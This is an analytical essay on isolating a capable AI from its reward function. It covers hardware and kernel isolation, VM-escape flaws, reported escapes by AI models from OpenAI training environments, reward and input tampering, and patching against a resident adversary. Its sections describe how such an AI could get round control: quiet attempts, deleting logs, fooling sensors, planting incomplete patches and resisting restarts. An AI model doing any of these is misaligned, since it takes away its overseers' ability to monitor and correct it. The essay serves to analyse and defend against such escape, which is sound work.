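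An enclave also does little to keep the scoring component running, because whoever controls the hypervisor can stop giving it processor time. The owners could treat a missing score as the lowest possible score, so that the mind gains nothing by stopping the component. For these reasons, an enclave is a reasonable additional barrier, but a poor choice as the only barrier between the mind and its reward function for several years.

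### Time protection, CHERI and separate machines

seL4's developers are working on a defence against timing channels called *time protection*. Programs leak through hardware that they share, so the kernel either gives each domain its own part of that hardware or resets the hardware before the next domain's turn. A large cache can be divided, while small caches and the parts that make guesses have to be reset. The reset may take longer if the last program left more to clear, which would itself be a signal. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed moment before it starts the next program. If a reset takes between 10 and 50 microseconds, every switch lasts 50. This is a form of Lampson's masking.

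The evidence for time protection is so far experimental. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* says that the group has evaluated the mechanisms but is still formalising what it would mean for them to be correct. The group has verified upper limits on how long seL4's operations take on one older processor, the ARM11, and the fixed waiting time needs such a limit. But the kernel can reset only what the hardware allows, and it can't reset a memory bus between turns if two processor cores are using it at once. Time protection also wouldn't prevent Rowhammer.

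CHERI, a project led by researchers at Cambridge and SRI International, changes the processor. In the simplest form of isolation, one base and bound covers a whole program. CHERI attaches a base and bound to each *pointer*, the number a program uses to find a piece of data, and the processor checks them at every access. CHERI calls these pointers capabilities, the same name seL4 uses for its records, but they are protected by the hardware rather than by the kernel.

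*Formal CHERI*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, explains why programs can't forge capabilities. Each capability is 128 bits long, plus a tag bit that marks it as genuine. A program can't address the tag directly, and any ordinary write to the memory holding the capability clears the tag. Code can reduce what a capability covers but not extend it, so a program with a capability for cells 40,000 to 40,099 can make one for cells 40,000 to 40,009 but not one that includes cell 40,100.

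The researchers used Isabelle/HOL, the same proof checker that seL4 uses, to prove that no code can increase the capabilities available to it during normal execution. They proved this first for CHERI-MIPS, an early design, and then for Morello, Arm's prototype based on one of its high-performance processors. As with seL4, the theorem covers any code an attacker could write, however capable the attacker is.

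The theorem is about the architecture, though, so it doesn't show that a particular chip follows the design. Tests generated from the formal design found bugs in some implementations, but none that weakened the protection that capabilities provide. Timing is a separate problem, and *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* cites other work on making speculation safe in CHERI processors. Rowhammer could also be a problem if it flipped a bit in a stored capability's bounds, because that could enlarge them without any instruction doing so.

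CHERI may be most useful for code that is far too long to prove correct. Researchers have adapted about six million lines of existing software to it, mostly with small changes. On a CHERI processor, many common memory errors stop the program instead of giving an attacker control. A large kernel would then have fewer flaws that the mind could use, though it might still have some.

Running the reward component on a separate machine is a cruder remedy but probably a better one. Spectre and Rowhammer both require the attacker to affect hardware it shares with the victim, and the two machines would share no cache or memory chips.

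The link between the machines can still carry a timing signal. If multiplying by some values of *a* takes slightly longer than multiplying by others, the mind could learn about *a* from how soon the replies arrive. People have carried out practical timing attacks on cryptography since at least 1996. The owners could prevent this one by sending each reply exactly on the second, even if the component finishes early.

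Other physical signals would remain. Mcilroy and colleagues list attacks that used radio emissions, power consumption, microphones, cameras and even a phone's ambient light sensor. The mind would need a sensor to use these signals, and the owners can make that harder with distance, a metal enclosure and a separate power supply. Nobody has proved that these measures are enough. The case for them is that very few routes are left, and each is weak.

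### Physics that the designers don't know

These remedies all address effects that people have already found. An adversary that understands physics better than the designers do might use an effect that nobody has found and no contract covers.

Yudkowsky's argument for this is based on *strong uncontainability*, an agent's ability to use strategies that depend on rules its opponents don't know. For example, a person from the tenth century who had to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through it, but would never think of an air conditioner. Even with complete plans for one, they wouldn't expect it to work, because they don't know how pressure is related to temperature. Past generations were wrong to think they knew all the rules, so ours may be too.

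He also gives reasons to doubt it. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. And an agent that can only make legal moves in noughts and crosses has no hidden moves. He leaves open whether an AI in a sandbox without rich output channels is more like the chemistry case or the air conditioner, and asks whether the most confidence anyone could reasonably have in the sandbox is closer to 20% or 80%.

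Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* argues that hidden moves are common because real things affect so many other real things. Someone playing chess in the real world can bribe the referee or swap the pieces while nobody is looking. A machine playing chess might use badly designed circuits as a radio.

Circuits have done something like this. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment with an *evolutionary algorithm*, which makes random changes to a set of designs and keeps the ones that score best. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, and it tested each design as a physical circuit. The goal was a signal that oscillated steadily 25,000 times a second, without the capacitors that engineers normally use for timing.

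Ten of the twenty runs succeeded. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably themselves. They picked up radio waves from nearby computers and amplified them, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Layzell had found he needed to reward a strong output, even if it was only noise, to get the process started, and this reward allowed those circuits to score well.

Some of the successful oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to depend on the oscilloscope measuring them. When Bird and Layzell simulated an oscillator with all the stray electrical effects they expected it to have, it didn't oscillate.

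This is good evidence that a search can find physical routes its designers never listed, even a search with no physics built into it. It isn't evidence of unknown laws, since radio was a century old and the experimenters worked out what the circuits were doing. The algorithm could also connect transistors in ways no engineer would allow and use any voltage between on and off, which software can't do.

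A program on an ordinary processor can only choose which instructions to run. The circuits are designed to push every voltage to high or low, so the program can affect the hardware's physical state only through this narrow digital interface. It can't rewire a transistor or set a voltage to an intermediate value such as 0.37.

Omohundro, following the physicist Sean Carroll, also argues that the known laws of physics predict the result of every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electron volts, away from extreme gravity. A chip that runs at about one volt gives an electron about one electron volt, a hundred billion times below that limit. CERN's largest accelerator exceeds the limit, but it needs 27 kilometres of superconducting magnets. Omohundro still expects very capable AIs to look for mistakes in our physics, and he wants designs that people can update if a mistake is found.

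This is a convincing reply to the idea that a program might stumble on new fundamental laws, but a much less convincing one to the idea that it might find new consequences of known laws. Rowhammer exploited well-known laws of electricity, but software designers had relied on a digital model that left out how densely packed memory cells behave under an unusual pattern of use. Researchers have also made an ordinary computer transmit on mobile phone frequencies just by controlling how a program uses memory. Software can therefore affect hardware in ways the manual doesn't describe, and nobody knows how many. If the mind shares a processor and memory with its reward function for years, Yudkowsky's lower figure seems closer to the truth.

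Interfering with a separate machine is much harder. Arbital's page gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which pulls very slightly on the Moon, though nobody could use that pull to control anything there. The mind's processor will likewise have some effect on a computer across the room. A 300-watt processor uses far more energy in a second than it takes to flip a bit, but getting that energy through the enclosure and into the right bit is difficult.

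The mind would also have little feedback to learn from. Layzell's algorithm measured every circuit it tried, so it could identify which changes helped. The mind would see at most a tagged score once a second, which would look the same after nearly every failed attempt. Better theory could make up for some of the missing feedback, but it would not reveal the peculiarities of a particular machine. When the experimenters replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, its frequency changed by as much as 30%.

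## What changes when the attacker is the isolated process itself?

An outside intruder who wanted to attack the reward component could buy the same model of computer and practise on it at home. The isolated process has to work inside one particular machine that belongs to someone else, but it has some advantages that an intruder would value highly.

### Inside and outside

| | Outside intruder | Resident adversary |
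|---|---|---|
| Running code | Must first find a way to do it | Does it from the start |
| Probing | Sends requests over a network, where the owners can limit them | Makes requests as fast as the processor allows |
| Services | Reaches the ones open to the public | Uses any that its work requires |
| Clock, memory, inputs and restarts | Controls its own computer | Depends on the owners |
| Failed attempts | May be hard to trace, and can resume from elsewhere | Come from a known program that the owners can stop |

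Starting with code on the machine is worth a great deal. Mythos Preview never managed to exploit Linux from another machine, whereas OpenAI's agents did so more than a thousand times from an ordinary account. (The two studies used different models, so the starting point explains only part of the difference.)

Constant probing matters most for flaws that depend on luck. Some work only when two events coincide, perhaps once in a billion tries. An intruder who gets ten requests a second past a firewall would need about three years, on average, to succeed once, while a resident program making a million system calls a second would need about 17 minutes.

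The mind can also study much of the machine directly. This helps it find faults that lie between components, even if the designers followed Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed an attacker would know the design. Suppose a checking program refuses any request to write to a file called REWARD, and compares names exactly, while the storage program treats capital and small letters as the same. A request to write to "reward" passes the check and changes the protected file. Each program follows its own rules, so testing either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three that might conflict in a similar way, so people rarely check them all.

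### What the owners control

The owners can hinder the mind in ways they could never hinder an intruder. They can give it a coarse clock, limit its memory, or pause it between two instructions without its noticing. They can also plant a decoy flaw and see whether the mind uses it, though a very capable mind might recognise the decoy.

Restarts can also be a powerful defense. If an attack takes 40 hours of continuous work and the owners restore a clean copy of the mind every 24 hours, the mind never finishes, provided that nothing survives the restart. But the reward function exists to guide the mind's learning, and the owners presumably want to keep what it learns, which could include its progress on the attack.

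The owners' other advantage is that they can notice failures. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt leads the owners to shut the mind down for good with probability d. If attempts are independent, the chance that the mind ever succeeds is

p / (p + (1 − p)·d)

Suppose each escape attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, and the owners stop the process permanently the first time they notice a failed attempt. If they never notice any, the process can keep trying and is certain to escape eventually. If they notice one failure in a hundred, its chance of ever escaping falls to about 9%, and if they notice half of them, to about 0.2%. But if the owners investigate each alarm, find nothing conclusive and restart the process, it again has unlimited attempts.

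*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents escaped from containers with planted flaws more often when they had a larger computing budget, and that some attempts ended when they crashed the container. Owners set such budgets, and crashes are easy to notice.

A more capable mind can raise p with better attacks and lower d with quieter ones. It can also do much of its search for flaws without making any attempts. If it has a copy of the Linux source code, it can look for flaws by reading, and the owners would have to understand its reasoning to tell this from ordinary work. Monitoring is therefore better at catching a mind that makes many attempts than one that plans for a year and makes one.

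### When the mind runs the machine

All of this assumes that the owners administer the machine. They might let the mind administer it, because installing updates, managing storage and reading logs are dull jobs that a capable program does well. The mind would then set the clock, allocate memory and decide when the machine restarts. It could also delete the record of a failed escape attempt before anyone saw it.

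The mind would then take over all the owners' advantages while keeping its own. In the formula, d would fall towards zero, so the mind's chance of success would approach certainty for any p above zero. A log with no alarms would also no longer be evidence of anything.

The owners would still control only what the mind's machine does not, including the power supply, the network equipment and the separate machines that hold the reward component. They could also have each log entry sent immediately to another machine that adds entries but never deletes them. The mind could still stop sending entries or send false ones, but it could not change entries that had already arrived.

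A compromise is to make the mind the administrator of a virtual machine while the owners run the host, which is the physical computer and the software beneath the virtual machine. The host still controls the real clock, memory and restarts. However, some attacks on hosts require administrator rights inside the virtual machine, so this arrangement gives the mind rights it might otherwise have had to steal.

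### Flaws in virtual machine hosts

Firecracker is a small open-source program from Amazon that uses KVM to run lightweight virtual machines. In October 2026 the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a flaw called PwnEscape that let a program in one of these virtual machines attack the host. According to iTnews, the flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which handles the packets that virtual machines send, and not in Firecracker or KVM. Most people drawing a diagram of such a system would label those two as the boundary.

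Yibelo explained that different parts of Linux could "trust different versions of the same packet", which is the same kind of fault as the disagreement over capital letters. Gerke reports in *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* that the kernel's developers traced the Linux fault to a version from 2008, and that an attacker can use it only by running code inside a virtual machine. A resident adversary could therefore have used it for 18 years, though it was almost irrelevant to an outside intruder.

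Yibelo's team at the company pwn.ai found the flaw during a contest run by the cloud company Vercel. According to Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud*, the search took three days and less than $700 of model use, with people directing the AI and checking its results. On Vercel's live systems, the researchers showed only that the flaw leaked some of the host's memory. They took full control of a host on their own laboratory machines, where they ran Firecracker with full privileges and without its *jailer*, a companion program that restricts what Firecracker can do if an attacker takes control of it. Amazon said its main cloud services were not affected. The result is strong evidence that the flaw was serious, but weaker evidence that an attacker could have used it to take over a carefully configured host.

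Three other flaws came to light the same year in different parts of virtual machine hosts. AWS described two of them in *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) and *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), and TecAdmin described the third in *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*.

| Month in 2026 | Where the flaw was | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| January | Firecracker's jailer | Someone overwrites files on the host |
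| April | Firecracker's own code for virtual devices | A virtual machine crashes Firecracker or perhaps runs code on the host |
| October | The host kernel's networking code | A virtual machine reads the host's memory or takes over the host |
| November | KVM, on some hosts with AMD processors | A virtual machine reads and writes the host's memory |

The November flaw came from an incomplete repair in 2022, and researchers used it to read about 127 gigabytes of memory on a commercial host. Like the April flaw, it required the attacker to have administrator rights inside the virtual machine. TecAdmin found no reports of anyone using the November flaw outside research.

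Four flaws are too few to estimate how common such mistakes are, but they show that a list of the components called "the boundary" can omit code that the boundary depends on. A better way to find the attack surface is to start with the isolated program and trace everything it can influence. The program makes system calls and shares hardware with the host, and its packets and files pass through host code that may be decades old. Its log entries appear in a log viewer, which could have a flaw in how it reads text. What the program writes may also persuade a person to change a setting, so the analysis should include people.

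A service that the isolated process is allowed to use can also give it a way out. OpenAI (2026) reported that AI models under test reached the internet in July 2026 through a flaw in a service they were allowed to use for installing software.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can exploit a service even if it has no flaw of that kind. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging information. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the company gave it permission to write to files in its home directory.

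The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging information. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging information was correct until someone gave the compiler a new permission. The compiler then had one authority from its user and another from Tymshare, and no way to specify which one to use when it opened a file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rule for deciding whether a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

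The same thing could happen on the mind's machine without a kernel failure. Suppose a backup service has permission to write to the reward component's memory, so that it can restore the component after a crash. The mind can't write there itself, but it can request that the service restore files. If it can get the service to restore the wrong data to the wrong place, the component changes. The seL4 integrity theorem still holds, because it rules out only unauthorised changes, and the owners authorised the service to write to that memory.

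Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, as seL4 does. Instead of naming a file, a user gives the compiler a capability for it, which identifies the file and grants permission to write to it. A user without a capability for the billing file therefore can't make the compiler write to it. Likewise, the mind could not get the backup service to write to the component's memory, provided the service accepts capabilities and not names. But programmers can easily build a service on seL4 that accepts names, which would bring back Hardy's problem.

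### Closing a path instead of guarding it

OpenAI first responded to the July incident mainly by strengthening its defenses. SecurityWeek reports that in August it moved untrusted code into stronger sandboxes and rearranged its networks so that breaking into one workload would not be enough to reach the internet. It also cut the number of connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* says OpenAI kept a few for metrics, logging and authentication.

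In tests OpenAI described in October, its AI agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of those connections, but no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from the monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the replacement, an "offline world" of stored web pages where models can practise browsing and using applications. OpenAI says neither training nor most testing needs the real internet.

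Removing a connection can be better than protecting it. Suppose a training environment has ten connections to the outside, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that the model can use. The chance that at least one does is about 40%. If engineers halve the risk in every connection, it falls to about 22%. If they instead remove eight of the ten and leave the other two as they are, it falls to about 10%. Removal also shrinks the trusted computing base, the code that the isolation relies on. And it still works against a more capable model, which may be better than its predecessors at defeating the protections on a connection.

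However, the path has to be completely closed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI says it had already built the offline world when a model used a misconfiguration to get outside it on 20 September. OpenAI paused the training and resumed it on 1 October. Most of what is public about the new arrangement comes from OpenAI, although Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems.

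Closing paths also has costs. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) cites an OpenAI security engineer who said that training needs many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. It also cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued that disconnecting AI data centres would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere. He doubted that this would be worthwhile for a company that did it alone. (Anthropic had begun to restrict its newest models' access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement.)

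Adler's objection applies to physically disconnecting the whole building, which seems to be more than OpenAI has done. OpenAI's statement that agents found no *easy* hidden route suggests that some physical connection remains and that software blocks it. Unplugging the cable would create a much firmer barrier than a rule that blocks traffic, because a misconfiguration could let data past the rule but could not reconnect the cable.

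The measure is also temporary for any model that OpenAI sells as a web-browsing agent, since customers will reconnect it to the internet. The internet was never the important path to the reward component. The equivalent step there would be to remove the backup service, the shared storage and everything else that connects the mind to the component, and keep only the link that carries records and scores.

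### Deceiving an intact component

Suppose the owners have done all this and the isolation is perfect, so nobody can change the component's code or steal its keys. The mind runs a warehouse, and the reward function gives it one point for each parcel that a scanner counts at the loading door. The mind can still earn a hundred points from one parcel by having a robot carry it past the scanner a hundred times. Each time, the component receives a genuine reading, computes the right score for it and attaches a valid tag.

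If the mind supplies the records itself, it doesn't need to move a parcel, because the component will also tag the score for a false record. That makes the component a confused deputy. The owners can prevent false records by connecting the scanner directly to the component, but moving a parcel will still work.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. Isolation deals with the first. The paper also points out that a reward function is a program that takes a string of bits, so people can run it on any input and see the result. They can't test the relationship between the world and the sensor readings this way. In the warehouse, the owners can check what score 100 scans should earn, but not how many different parcels those scans represent.

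Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes an extreme version of input tampering, using a hypothetical device called a *delusion box* that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it chooses. A reward-seeking agent's observations include its reward, so it can give itself the maximum, 1, at every step.

Their argument gives a threshold for when it will. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that it has such a box, and let r be its average reward if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least P, even if the agent gets nothing when there is no box. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in the case where there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P is greater than P·r + (1 − P), which simplifies to

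P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that averages 0.6 will use the box by the time it is about 71% sure that it has one. An agent that averages 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure, because honest work already earns it nearly as much as the box would.

Ring and Orseau compared this agent with three others. An agent that pursues a goal defined by its observations also uses the box, and so does one that tries to predict what it will observe, since it can make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. These are idealised agents that no real computer could run, and Ring and Orseau argue for most of their conclusions without formally proving them. But the reward-seeking agent's reason for cheating doesn't depend on the idealisation, only on there being an easier way to get the reward than doing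 the work.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" also considers a world that can rewrite the agent's code. Under simplified conditions, the reward-seeking agent then has the same best strategy as an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged. It already gets the maximum reward by using the delusion box to alter its own inputs, so the only remaining threat is a change to its code. If a real mind behaved this way, it would have a reason to resist restarts and repairs, which are two of the owners' main advantages.

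Isolating the component can make input tampering more attractive. If the mind and the reward function share a camera, a mind that covers the lens also blinds itself, and it may need the view to do anything else. Everitt and colleagues note that this disincentive disappears when the reward function has its own sensors. Yet the owners would install separate sensors to stop the mind from sending false records. They could reduce the problem by using several kinds of sensor, such as scales and customers' receipts as well as the scanner, so that the mind has to falsify all their readings consistently, though a more capable mind would be better at doing so.

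Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect the reward process indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. They give little argument for this. Their view seems too pessimistic about the reward process's code, since a proof can rule out whole classes of attack however capable the attacker is. It seems about right for the inputs, because nobody has anything comparable to such a proof for them.

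### Ignoring the scores, or building a successor

The mind could also leave the component and its sensors alone and delete the part of its own code that learns from the scores. To prevent this, the owners could put the learning step behind the boundary too. A protected program would hold the numbers that determine how the mind thinks and adjust them after each score. The mind could run them but not change them. This would prevent simple deletion, but the owners would have to protect far more than before, because a large mind might take up hundreds of gigabytes. The mind would also lose the ability to improve its own code, which may be why the owners wanted such a mind.

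Even then, the mind could write a second mind that has no reward component and run it as part of its own calculations. The processor and kernel would handle this as ordinary work in memory the mind is allowed to use, and no memory protection distinguishes thinking about a program from running it. Ring and Orseau's second model allows something similar, since each of the agent's actions includes a description of the agent that will act next. Isolation can keep such a successor on the machine, and limits on memory and processor time can keep it small, but neither can make it care about the original scores.

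The owners have some leverage if the mind wants things from outside the boundary. They could supply computing time or carry out the mind's instructions only when it presents recent scores with valid tags. If it ignored the component, it would lose both. But this gives the mind a reason to obtain high scores, and fooling the scanner may be the easiest way to get them.

### Removing the motive

Everitt and colleagues would rather design an agent that has no reason to tamper. Their main example is a small simulated world with rocks and diamonds. The agent should bring diamonds to a goal area, so each diamond there earns 1 point and each rock loses 1. But the agent can also flip a switch that makes each rock worth 1 point too. With one diamond and two rocks, bringing only the diamond earns 1 point, while flipping the switch and bringing all three objects earns 3.

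An ordinary reward-seeking agent compares a reward of 1 for honest work with 3 for flipping the switch, and flips it. Everitt and colleagues describe an alternative, *current-RF optimization*, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. Under that function, a goal area with one diamond and two rocks is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the agent prefers honest work. If S is the state of the world and Θ the setting of the reward function, the agent at time k sums R(S, Θₖ) over future states, using the present setting Θₖ even if the setting later changes.

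The design has a weakness if the reward function is wrong at first. Suppose it mistakenly rewards rocks, and a person in the simulated world will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that considers how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the person and keep collecting rocks. A variant that plans as if its current goals will never change neither avoids the person nor touches the switch, and ends up collecting diamonds.

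Input tampering needs a different remedy, such as basing the reward on what the mind believes about the warehouse instead of what the scanner reports. A mind that carries one parcel past the scanner a hundred times still believes it has shipped one parcel, so it earns one point. This works only if the reward function can read the mind's beliefs correctly, and the mind might drift into beliefs that the function misreads. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* adds that the mind needs an accurate model of its surroundings, although a mind without one would have simpler and more serious problems.

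Both remedies assume that the mind pursues the objective its designers wrote down. Everitt and colleagues explicitly leave aside the possibility that training produces a mind with different goals. The mind in the reward example already wants to alter the component and can edit most of its own code, so its owners could not count on it to keep a new objective. They would have had to build it with that objective from the start.

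## Can patching keep up with a resident adversary?

If owners can't remove the mind's motive, they have to fix the flaws it could exploit. Maintainers of most software do this by *patching*, repairing flaws one at a time as people find them.

### The patch cycle

In the patching cycle, someone discovers a flaw and reports it to the maintainers, who write and release a fix, and users then install it. Rescorla's 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?* compares two ways this cycle can begin. If a well-meaning researcher finds the flaw first, most attackers learn of it only when the maintainers publish the fix. If an attacker finds it first, a small group exploits it in private until someone else discovers it, most likely because the group attacks an alert operator.

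The *patch window* is the time from when an attacker can first use a flaw to when the fix is installed. Maintainers often can't tell how long it lasted. Shi, Zou and colleagues point out in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* that a vendor may not know when an attacker found a flaw, and that some users wait a long time to install fixes.

Each step works only if the attacker is limited in some way:

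| Step | What people assume about the attacker |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Hasn't found the flaw yet, or will give it away by using it |
| Report | Can't read the report, and won't find the flaw while the maintainers are busy |
| Fix | Can't influence the repair or find a way around it |
| Release | Needs weeks to work out the flaw from the fix |
| Installation | Won't reach this machine before its owner updates it |

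AI has made finding flaws much faster than checking and patching them. In April 2026, according to Carlini and colleagues, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had people check the most serious findings first to avoid flooding the maintainers. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) also describes maintainers having to sort through more reports in the same limited time. Meanwhile, anyone with a similar model could have found some of the same flaws.

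### Karger and Schell's attack on Multics

People criticised this way of working, now often called *penetrate and patch*, long before AI sped it up. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) described their attacks on Multics, a time-sharing system designed with security as a main goal. The US Air Force wanted to know whether it could process secret and top-secret material on one Multics machine. *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002) reprints the report with a commentary.

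Karger and Schell broke into Multics, although they thought it much better than its rivals. They called the insecurity of contemporary operating systems a fundamental weakness that nobody could correct with "patches", "fix-ups" or "add-ons". Like Anderson's panel, they did not accept a failed attack as evidence that a system was secure. For open use, they wanted Multics rebuilt around a small kernel that someone could verify. Honeywell, the manufacturer, instead put out a press release that Karger and Schell say was false. It said that the Air Force had found some problems, that all of them were fixed, and that Multics was now "certified".

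They also showed that an attacker can use the repair process. They planted a *trap door*, a hidden way past the protections, in the Multics development system at MIT, and Honeywell then delivered it to the Pentagon with the rest of the software. The trap door was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Auditors at General Motors found it about a year after the report appeared, and only because it returned an odd error. The report also described how a trap door in the compiler could reinsert itself each time someone recompiled the compiler, so recompiling everything from the source code would not necessarily remove it. Ken Thompson later built one like this for an early version of Unix.

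Most of the world kept patching anyway, and for most purposes it worked well enough. An ordinary software company with millions of customers can survive a few break-ins, and it uses what it learns from each break-in to protect its other customers.

### When there is only one victim

Rescorla's analysis helps to show why the mind's owners are in a different position. Let C_pub be the cost of the attacks that follow the publication of a flaw, C_priv the cost of the private attacks before that, and p_r the chance that an attacker finds the flaw independently. A researcher who reports the flaw causes a cost of C_pub. One who keeps quiet causes an expected cost of p_r(C_priv + C_pub), if every rediscovery is by an attacker. Reporting is therefore better only when

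p_r(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If C_pub is 100 and C_priv is 20, reporting a flaw is worthwhile only if an attacker had at least an 83% chance of finding it anyway. Rescorla doubted that the chance was usually that high, so he doubted that hunting for flaws did much good.

For the mind's owners, C_priv is instead the larger loss. They have one machine and can pause the mind while they install a fix, so C_pub might be 1. C_priv, the loss of the reward component, might be 1,000. Hunting for flaws is then worthwhile if the mind has more than about a 0.1% chance of finding each one.

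If the mind finds a flaw first, the owners have no earlier victims to warn them. A mind that gains the kernel's privileges could change its reward function and then interfere with later updates, so a patch that arrives the next day might fix the flaw without undoing the damage. Restoring a clean copy would help only if the mind hadn't reached that copy too.

### Turning a fix into an attack

A published fix shows which lines of code were wrong. Working backwards from those lines to an exploit used to take time and specialist skill. The WannaCry worm of 2017, for example, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the fix for the flaw it used.

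In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) measured how much of this work the company's models could do. An *N-day* is a publicly known flaw that some machines still have. They used 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the code that web pages send to a browser. For each fix, the model received the changed lines, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working versions of the component from before and after the fix. It had no internet access and did not receive the maintainers' test for the repair. An exploit counted only if it read a random secret from a file that JavaScript can't normally reach, and if it worked only on the unpatched version.

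Mythos Preview found ways to crash unpatched Firefox using 14 of the 18 flaws and built working exploits for eight. Claude Opus 4.8, the next best model, built two. Mythos Preview's first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Mozilla had put the fix for the flaw used in that first exploit in its public source code 18 days before releasing it in Firefox. The median gap for all the fixes was 19 days, which is short by industry standards.

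The second test was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows. For each of 21 fixes, the model received the compiled kernel files from before and after, an automatic reconstruction of the unpatched code, a list of the changed functions, and Microsoft's short public notice. The flaws were newer than the training data of every model in the test. Mythos Preview crashed the kernel with 18 of them within six hours. It used eight of the flaws to go from an ordinary account to full control of the machine, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft had rated one of those eight "Exploitation Unlikely".

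The results have limits. The Firefox exploits worked on the JavaScript component running by itself, and in the full browser an attacker would still have been inside a sandbox. Mythos Preview also failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in both tests. Xiao and colleagues add that a real campaign takes time to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. A resident adversary can skip the first two steps. The Windows test put the model in almost the same position as a resident adversary, running code from an ordinary account on the machine whose kernel it was attacking.

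The owners of a single machine can at least install fixes faster than a large company does. Microsoft's Autopatch service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a fleet's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. The mind's owners could pause it as soon as a fix became public and restart it an hour later with the fix installed. They would have to watch the source code as well as the release announcements, and often build the software themselves. They would also have to pause the mind very often. When OpenAI finished its Linux search, more than half of the flaws had no public fix, so owners who waited for every fix would have kept the mind switched off throughout.

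Cutting the mind off from news about fixes is easier, but it doesn't help with flaws that the mind finds for itself.

### If the mind helps to write the fixes

AI systems now write many of the fixes too. When Anthropic reported its first Firefox flaw to Mozilla, it included a patch written by Claude. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) says that OpenAI sent maintainers 304 critical findings on Linux, each with a candidate patch.

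If the owners had the mind patch its own boundary, it would learn of every flaw before they could install the fix. It could also write a patch that blocks the reported attack but leaves a close variant open. People do this by accident, as with the incomplete KVM fix of 2022, which left a hole for four years. A reviewer might therefore find it hard to tell whether the mind had done it deliberately. The simplest precaution is to keep the mind from maintaining its own boundary, though that gives up what may be the fastest help.

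### How many flaws are too many?

A simple model shows why the number of flaws matters so much. Suppose the boundary starts with N flaws, any of which would let the mind through. The maintainers fix each one in advance with probability d, and the mind finds each remaining one with probability r. A particular flaw then defeats the boundary with probability r(1 − d), since the maintainers have to miss it and the mind has to find it. If the flaws are independent, the boundary holds with probability

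(1 − r(1 − d))^N

With r at 0.5, so that the mind finds half of what the maintainers miss, this gives:

| Share fixed in advance (d) | 10 flaws | 100 flaws | 1,000 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

Fixing 99% of flaws is enough for a boundary with 10 flaws but almost useless for one with 1,000, where about ten flaws remain and the mind can expect to find five. Each time the number of flaws grows tenfold, the maintainers have to cut the share they miss to a tenth to be equally safe. Linux belongs near the right-hand column, since OpenAI's agents alone found 948 flaws they could exploit.

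The mind's ability affects the chance that isolation holds less than one might expect. With 10 flaws and 99% fixed, raising r from 0.5 to its maximum of 1 lowers that chance from 95% to 90%. But a more capable mind may also be able to use flaws that nobody else could, which raises N.

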